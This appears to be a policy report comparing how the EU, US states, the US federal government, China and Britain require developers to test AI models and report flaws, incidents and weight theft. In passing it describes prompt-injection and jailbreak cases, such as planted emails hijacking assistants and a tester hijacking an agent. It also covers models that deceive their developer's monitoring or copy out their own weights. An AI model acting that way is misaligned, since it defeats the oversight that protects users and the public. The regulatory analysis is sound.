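Benchmarks go out of date when models can solve them, which is a good reason to keep the tests flexible but a weaker one for letting each company choose its own limits. The limit on how much a model may help with a biological weapon is a judgement about harm to the public, and it need not change with every new model. The Code already sets a common minimum for security by describing an attacker with €1 million. It could also set common limits for the most serious risks and leave companies to choose the tests. Without them, the main check on a lenient limit is the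 AI Office, which can read the company's justification and challenge it.

### The Commission's enforcement powers

During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed compliance with them, but could not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can demand information, require access to a model so that it can run its own evaluations, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

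The AI Office still regards informal talks as its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for when talks are not enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. With so few people to examine the work of some of the world's largest technology companies, the AI Office will probably depend heavily on the developers' own reports and on outside evaluators.

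Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent violation, and must first let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. It must take the provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading information or refuses access to its model, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by preventing the AI Office from testing the model.

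## 2025 and 2026: American states and federal agencies address frontier models

In the United States, the binding rules written for the most capable AI models are state laws. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require large developers to publish how they assess their models and protect the weights, and to report certain incidents to the state. The federal government tests models mostly by agreement with their developers, and Congress is considering bills that would override the state laws.

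### Which developers California's law covers

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

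As with the EU's threshold, efficient training could keep a very capable model below the limit. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 2027 and every year after.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.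 A prompt injection that leaks one person's inbox does not meet this definition.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum for any of these, so a Californian developer could describe fairly weak security and still comply. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, describes an attacker whom the defences must stop. Regulators can enforce a framework once it is published, because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, but this also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less in it.

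When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

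### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

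Only the deception category covers an event that has hurt nobody. It might apply if a coding agent doing ordinary work inside the company hid its actions from the software that monitors it.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

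California's public-records law does not apply to developers' incident reports, so journalists cannot demand them. The state may pass them to the federal government or other agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

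### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not stop them from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern.

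This protection matters most where the duty to report is weakest. A security engineer who learned that someone had stolen a model's weights could tell the attorney general if the danger was serious enough, even though the company would not have to report the theft.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them.

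### New York's RAISE Act and the law in Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor had objected that the original lacked "adequate specificity" and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the Act close to California's SB 53, and the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies that law's thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

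New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying its determination. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. Large developers must also register with the office every two years and share its costs. The office can make further rules, which may require more reporting. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

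Illinois restored both in July 2026. Auditors must be independent and have expertise in frontier-model safety, and each year they must assess whether a large developer substantially complies with the law, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The developer must then publish a redacted version of the audit report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
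| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
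| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

### Stolen weights, dangerous jailbreaks and unexploited flaws

If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and nothing else happens, neither California nor New York requires a report, because nobody has died or been injured. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Even if the theft cost the developer billions, it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised, because the intruder, rather than the model, caused the loss. A report could be required if the model had copied out its own weights by deceiving its developer's monitoring.

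This is the most serious weakness in the two laws, because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy and the authorities can do most before anyone uses it. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered a theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that provision. In Europe, companies that signed the Code of Practice must report such a theft within five days. A listed American developer might have to disclose it to investors under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, though the authorities would learn little about the danger from that disclosure. Greenberg Traurig reports that Illinois's definition covers "certain" unauthorised access to weights, so it too has conditions.

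A jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help make a pathogen is not reportable either, unless catastrophic harm follows. It doesn't fall under the deception category, which requires the model to deceive its developer. Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew of the jailbreak and kept claiming that its safeguards blocked such requests could violate that ban, but it could avoid this by no longer making the claim.

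The same is true of an unexploited flaw that the developer finds in its own tests. It might appear in the summary that accompanies the next release, or in the confidential summary on internal use, if it affects a catastrophic risk. But neither law requires a separate report or sets a deadline for fixing the flaw. New York's new office might fill part of this gap through its rules, which can impose "additional reporting or publication requirements". However, a developer might argue that the office cannot use this power to widen a definition that legislators deliberately narrowed.

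### The federal duty of 2023 and its revocation

The federal government briefly had a broader reporting rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, their measures to protect the weights and the results of their red-team tests. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold that California later adopted. The test results could have included a dangerous jailbreak that nobody had yet used. No American law now specifically requires developers to report such a jailbreak.

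In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because it rested on an executive order, not a statute.

### Voluntary testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that began as the AI Safety Institute, tests models more directly than any other federal body. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

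NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In 2025 NIST's testers found that an outsider could combine two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack to control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, but no law required it to invite the testers or act on their findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

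Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second voluntary scheme. It directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and to invite developers of qualifying models to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. It also ordered the creation of a Treasury-led clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities. The administration finalised the tests in August, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The tests measure how well a model can attack other systems, so a model that scores poorly and raises no concern could still be easy to hijack through a planted email.

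The scheme is hard to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

Companies may also find it hard to refuse, even though the order is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications." The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that knows the government may do this has a strong reason to cooperate, even if the order lets it refuse.

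The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer supervision might speed up coordination between agencies, but it could also make developers and the public less willing to trust the centre's results.

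### When NIST's guidance becomes binding

NIST has been adapting two of its general security documents to AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It is also writing "control overlays" for its catalogue of security controls, which includes measures such as limits on who may use an account. Each overlay selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of system. NIST's August 2025 plan included overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. An overlay for agents could, for example, turn the general rule that a program should have few privileges into specific limits on an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

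Private companies do not have to follow either document unless something else makes it binding. Federal agencies, however, must already protect their systems with controls from NIST's catalogue, and an agency can add an overlay to the requirements for a particular system. Cloud services that agencies use generally must meet a set of controls from the same catalogue. An AI developer that sells to the government can therefore be bound by NIST's controls, although a new overlay would not apply automatically.

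Contracts can also make security guidance binding. The Defense Department's standard clause for contractors that handle its sensitive unclassified information requires them to follow a NIST security standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A hospital or bank could write the AI profile into its contract with a vendor, and could then sue if the vendor ignored it.

California's and New York's laws can make the NIST profile enforceable indirectly. Both require a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards. If the developer commits in its framework to following the NIST profile and then does not, it has violated the framework, and the state can seek a penalty.

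### Federal bills that would override state law

No federal statute overrides the state frontier laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. According to Biometric Update, the White House asked Congress in a March 2026 policy framework to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development, but to let them keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers.

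Several proposals followed, but none has become law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on model development for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

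Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has the most detailed provisions on incidents. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a critical safety incident to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if no one is hurt. Developers would report these incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks arising from their models, which might include a working jailbreak for biological weapons that no one had yet misused. Developers would still not have to report an ordinary flaw that no one had exploited.

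The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their safeguards continuously. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

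### One federal rule or separate state rules

The White House argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This argument is good when applied to incident reports, because if a foreign intelligence service steals a model, federal agencies are better placed to respond than a state office that mainly deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Federal agencies can also run classified tests that a state cannot.

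The argument from cost is weaker. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) instead calls the three laws substantially harmonised and says they have created a de facto national standard. Comparing the texts supports the second view for California and New York. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines and can reuse most of its report. The cost would rise if more states added their own audits, or if New York's office wrote much stricter rules.

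Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, he stressed that there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. States can also try different rules, and Illinois's audits will show whether outside auditors find problems that a developer's own reports leave out.

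The stronger objection to overriding state law is that Congress could remove the existing duties before agreeing on replacements. Companies would then be subject only to a voluntary scheme whose terms are secret. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by creating a federal duty broader than the state duties it displaces. California and New York can also let developers satisfy their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still require a copy of every report.

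## 2021 to 2026: compulsory flaw reports in China and a voluntary AI code in Britain

China requires companies to tell the government about a newly found flaw in their products within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. The EU's AI Act and the American frontier laws contain no such rule. Britain instead published a detailed voluntary code on AI security. The difference between China and Britain is smaller for AI, because Chinese officials wrote the two-day rule for ordinary software and hardware, and it may not apply to a chatbot that runs only on its maker's servers. Britain's Parliament is also in the last stages of considering a bill that would require more companies to report attacks.

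### China's two-day rule

The rule comes from provisions on flaws in "network products" that three Chinese bodies issued on 12 July 2021. The provisions took effect that September, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). The lawyers Duan and Xie (2021) say that the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates supervision and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is in overall charge of it. The third body is the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

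Article 7 applies once the maker of a network product learns of a flaw, whether from its own testers or from outsiders. The maker must verify the flaw, assess its potential harm, and warn the supplier if the flaw is in a supplied component. Within two days it must report the flaw to MIIT, giving the product's name and version and describing the problem. It must also fix the flaw promptly. If users need to act, the maker must explain the risk and the remedy and give them technical support, as the law firm Garrigues notes. The two-day deadline applies even if no fix exists, so MIIT will often learn of a flaw while every copy of the product is still vulnerable.

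Companies must also give outsiders a way to report flaws and keep logs of those reports for at least six months, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. An inspector could use the logs to check when a company learned of a flaw. Garrigues reports that the authorities can fine a maker up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for failing to fix or report a flaw.

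The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarises Article 4 as making it illegal to collect, sell or publish information on flaws. The Chinese text bans doing these things *illegally*, which leaves room for ordinary research. The provisions encourage researchers to tell the maker what they find and do not require them to tell MIIT. But researchers may not:

- publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless they have consulted the maker and the ministries have assessed the case
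- publish details of flaws in systems that network operators are using
- release tools designed to exploit flaws
- publish during major national events without the police ministry's consent
- give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker

The ban on sharing abroad is awkward for AI because one attack often works on several companies' models. A researcher in Shanghai who found such an attack could report it to each developer, including the American ones. But if the attack counts as a "vulnerability", which the provisions do not define, the researcher could not send it to the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh or to a shared international centre like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025.

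MIIT made an example of a company within months. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ban on foreign sharing allows such reports. MIIT heard about the flaw from someone else about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months. Whether Article 7 bound Alibaba is debatable, since Log4j was not its product, though Alibaba may have built Log4j into its own software. Other Chinese companies would still have concluded that it was safer to tell the ministry.

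### Whether an AI system is a "network product"

Under the 2021 provisions, network products include hardware and software. An email assistant that customers install on their own computers clearly qualifies, and so does a coding agent. If hidden text can hijack the assistant, its Chinese maker should report the flaw to MIIT within two days.

It is less clear whether the two-day reporting duty covers a hosted chatbot. China's Cybersecurity Law, on which the provisions rest, refers to network "products and services", while the provisions refer only to products. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, assigns the duty to network operators, which include online service providers. The Record assigns it to vendors. The structure of the provisions supports The Record's reading, because Article 7 addresses makers of products, and the separate article on operators requires them to verify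 and repair flaws but does not mention a report.

A company that runs a chatbot still has duties under the Cybersecurity Law itself, which requires providers of services as well as products to fix flaws at once, tell users and report to the authorities "in accordance with regulations". The law sets no deadline in days. A chatbot company could argue that no regulation yet sets out how to report a flaw in a service, and MIIT could reply that an app and the model behind it are one product. MIIT's argument would be stronger against a company that sells a program with a built-in model than against one that offers only a web page.

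Published model weights are a borderline case. They are files of numbers, not software in the everyday sense, but developers normally release them with the code needed to run them, and customers install the two together. If MIIT treats the package as a product, a Chinese developer has to report flaws that foreign researchers find in a model used worldwide.

### Tests and pass marks for public chatbots

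China regulates generative AI separately, under interim measures in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models used only within a company. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of the algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a company needs to do both before launching a general-purpose chatbot.

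A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes what the assessment should cover. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, which helps explain why so much of a security standard covers model output.

The provider builds banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and has people, keyword filters or another model judge the answers. The pass marks, which date from a technical document of February 2024, are:

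| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A provider in China knows before testing what result it needs, and the limit on needless refusals stops it from passing by making the model refuse everything. The EU's Article 15 sets no requirement this definite.

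But the pass marks don't measure how well a model resists attack. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, while an attacker chooses questions deliberately and can keep rewording a request until it works. The standard also requires providers to watch for malicious inputs and look for flaws in the software they build on, but it sets no comparable pass marks for either, so an assistant could pass the content tests and still forward its owner's emails to a stranger.

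The standard is formally a recommendation, but it has more force than Britain's code because officials can refer to it when deciding whether a public service may launch.

The interim measures also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the model from generating it, correct the problem by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. This duty covers many jailbreaks, whether or not they count as vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether the provider must report illegal text that appeared only in its own tests.

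### Incident reports and the amended Cybersecurity Law

China has also had national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents since 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or operates networks in China or provides services through them, so they cover a hosted AI service whatever the word "product" means. Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules* explains that an incident is an event that harms a network, an information system or its data and adversely affects the state, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, a vulnerability, a malfunction or human error. A vulnerability that has caused no harm is therefore not an incident.

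Companies must report only incidents above certain thresholds, such as a leak of personal information about more than a million people or direct losses above 5 million yuan. The deadlines are very short:

- one hour for operators of critical infrastructure
- two hours for central government bodies
- four hours for most other operators

A chatbot company that discovered from its logs that someone had extracted a million users' conversations would have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, compared with 72 hours to notify regulators under the GDPR. A leak of one customer's correspondence through a planted email would fall far below the Chinese thresholds.

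China's Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under a new article, the state is to support AI research and the building of computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and security supervision. The article sets tasks for officials but gives companies no new duty to test a model or report a flaw. The amendments matter more for their fines, which can now reach 10 million yuan when a breach of security duties has the gravest consequences.

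### Whether the reports help Chinese hackers

Western researchers worry that the two-day rule supplies China's intelligence services with unfixed flaws. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that China-based hackers were using such flaws more, and that the first full year of the reporting rule was a likely reason. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports in a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They found that MIIT passes the reports to China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service.

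Microsoft's finding is a correlation, and hackers could have become more active for other reasons, such as bigger budgets. Cary and Del Rosso's finding is better supported, but it is only evidence of access to the reports. Neither source traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. It would be surprising if an intelligence service with access to a list of unrepaired flaws never used it, but that is an inference.

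China's stated purpose is defensive. When MIIT published a draft of the rules in 2019, it said the aim was to carry out the Cybersecurity Law and strengthen the management of vulnerabilities, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019). According to Mok's summary, the final rules are meant to get flaws patched and published in good time and to help users take precautions. This rationale has some merit, because a ministry that knows about a flaw in a common program can warn a power company that has never heard of the program's maker. But the ministry could give that warning without letting an intelligence bureau see the same reports, and the ban on sharing flaws abroad withholds the warning from foreign users who face the same risk.

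The concern may be greater for AI than for ordinary software. A report about a database flaw loses most of its value once customers install the patch, but a new form of prompt injection may keep working, including on other companies' models.

### Britain's code for AI

Britain's science ministry published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover everything from the design of a system to the disposal of its data, and are addressed to both the developers of models and the organisations that run systems built on them. The code uses "shall" for what it treats as essential and "should" for what it recommends, but neither is legally binding.

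Under the ninth principle, on testing, developers shall assess the security of every model or system before they release it, and operators shall test a system before they deploy it. Both should use independent testers with skills relevant to AI, and developers should share the findings with operators. Without those findings, a firm that builds an email assistant on a rented model has little way of knowing where the model is weak.

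Another principle is that developers and operators should publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Under the code, developers should also supply security updates where possible, and treat major updates as new versions and test them again. The code contains no instruction for companies to report flaws to the government.

The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. In early 2026 it published a full European standard, EN 304 223, based on the same 13 principles. These publications bring the code to readers outside Britain, and a hospital or bank can require a vendor by contract to follow a recognised standard. But EN 304 223 is not one of the standards that the European Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of compliance with that Act.

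### What British law already requires

Only a few binding British rules apply to flaws in AI systems, and none is specific to AI. Since April 2024, makers of consumer products that connect to the internet or a network have had to publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when people who report them will get an acknowledgement and status updates. Makers must also state how long they will supply security updates, and may not use easily guessed default passwords. The regulator can fine them up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

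A smart speaker with an AI assistant is such a product, but a chatbot on a website is not, so the chatbot's maker need not publish a contact. Even the speaker's maker does not have to repair a reported flaw. If it commits to two years of updates, it must state that period, and customers can decide whether it is long enough.

British data-protection law keeps the GDPR's duties on security and breach notices. Regulations from 2018 also require operators of essential services, and the larger cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces, to manage security risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. As in the EU, a breach or an incident triggers these reporting duties. A researcher who looks for flaws without permission may still break the Computer Misuse Act.

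The British government may go further on liability. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that Britain has for years relied on voluntary codes to improve software security. The budget of October 2026 promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable when insecure technology leads to a breach. The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and the government has not said whether it is considering lawsuits by victims, statutory duties for vendors or both.

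### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend the 2018 regulations and extend them to data centres and managed service providers. It is not yet law, and the two houses still have to agree on a text. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the House of Lords is due to consider the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that one of the Commons votes on 24 November was on a motion to reject a Lords amendment.

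Under the Bill, a regulated company would send its regulator a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would get copies. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data-centre operators would then have to identify and notify the customers the incident had probably harmed.

Business Quarter notes that the Bill would also cover significant incidents that compromise a system's security without disrupting the service. This matters for AI because an assistant could secretly forward its users' correspondence while otherwise working normally. A firm that hosts an AI assistant for business customers could be covered as a cloud or managed service provider, but a small developer that only sells the firm a model probably would not be.

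Ministers began to add AI to the Bill late in its passage. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how "near misses can be identified and reported" and how to learn from AI incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so AI companies would not face detailed duties as soon as the Bill passed.

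The scope of the amendment is disputed. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. If so, Britain would move almost directly from a voluntary code to compulsory inspection. Much would depend on the secondary legislation, and a British regulator might find it hard to inspect a Californian company with no British office.

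Others think the Bill does too little. A House of Lords committee said in November that the Bill would set useful minimum requirements but was limited in scope (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). It would not cover most of the public sector. In October the Lords had defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of hostile foreign powers.

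### What each government would learn about a new flaw

If a tester finds that hidden text can make a company's AI assistant leak files, whether the government learns of the flaw depends on the country. In China, it also depends on how the company supplies the assistant.

| What has happened | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A tester finds the flaw in an assistant that customers install | Report to MIIT within two days | No report |
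| A tester finds the same flaw in a hosted assistant | Probably a report, but with no clear deadline | No report |
| Users jailbreak a public chatbot into producing illegal text | Correct the model and report | No report under cybersecurity law |
| An attacker steals personal data on a million customers | Report within four hours | Report within 72 hours |

In theory, MIIT would learn the most. But a company that must report every flaw within two days has a reason to look for fewer, or to describe what its testers find as a quality problem. A British company can test as much as it likes without triggering a reporting deadline, so its customers may never hear what it found. The near-miss reports that Narayan mentioned might narrow this gap but not close it. A planted email that a filter stopped at the last moment is a near miss in the usual sense, but a weakness that only the company's own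 tester has seen probably is not.

The British government's one other source of information is its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before release. Narayan confirmed that it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Such tests could reveal a flaw that no British law would require the developer to report, but they cover only the most advanced models and depend on the developers' cooperation. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the previous weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to the models.

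## September 2026: compulsory reporting of exploited flaws in digital products

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the EU's cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their digital products. This requirement comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), and is the first EU-wide duty on manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities. It applies to AI assistants that people install, but generally not to chatbots they use only in a browser. The Act's duties to test products and repair flaws start on 11 December 2027.

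### What manufacturers must report, and when

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that connects to a device or network, together with any remote processing it depends on. A manufacturer is anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. Unlike NIS 2, the Act has no minimum company size.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident, which harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could lead to malicious code running on a user's system. The Act's preamble describes severe incidents as attacks on the manufacturer's own development,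 production or maintenance, such as inserting malicious code into its updates. Poisoning an assistant's training data would probably qualify too, even before any customer was harmed.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
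| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The early warning can be brief. The 72-hour notification describes the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the manufacturer has done and what users can do. The final report adds the severity, the impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker.

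The 14-day deadline for the final report fits AI flaws badly. A filter that blocks one wording of a prompt injection is a mitigating measure, so the report may be due while other wordings still work. If the manufacturer finds no mitigation, the final report has no due date, although the authorities can ask for an interim report.

The Commission reads "becoming aware" in line with existing guidance on data breaches, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Under that guidance, the reporting period starts when a company is reasonably certain that the event has happened. A customer's complaint about a strange email would therefore not start it, but a log showing that the assistant had followed the email's instructions probably would.

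The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and how to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is too slow, the authorities may inform users directly.

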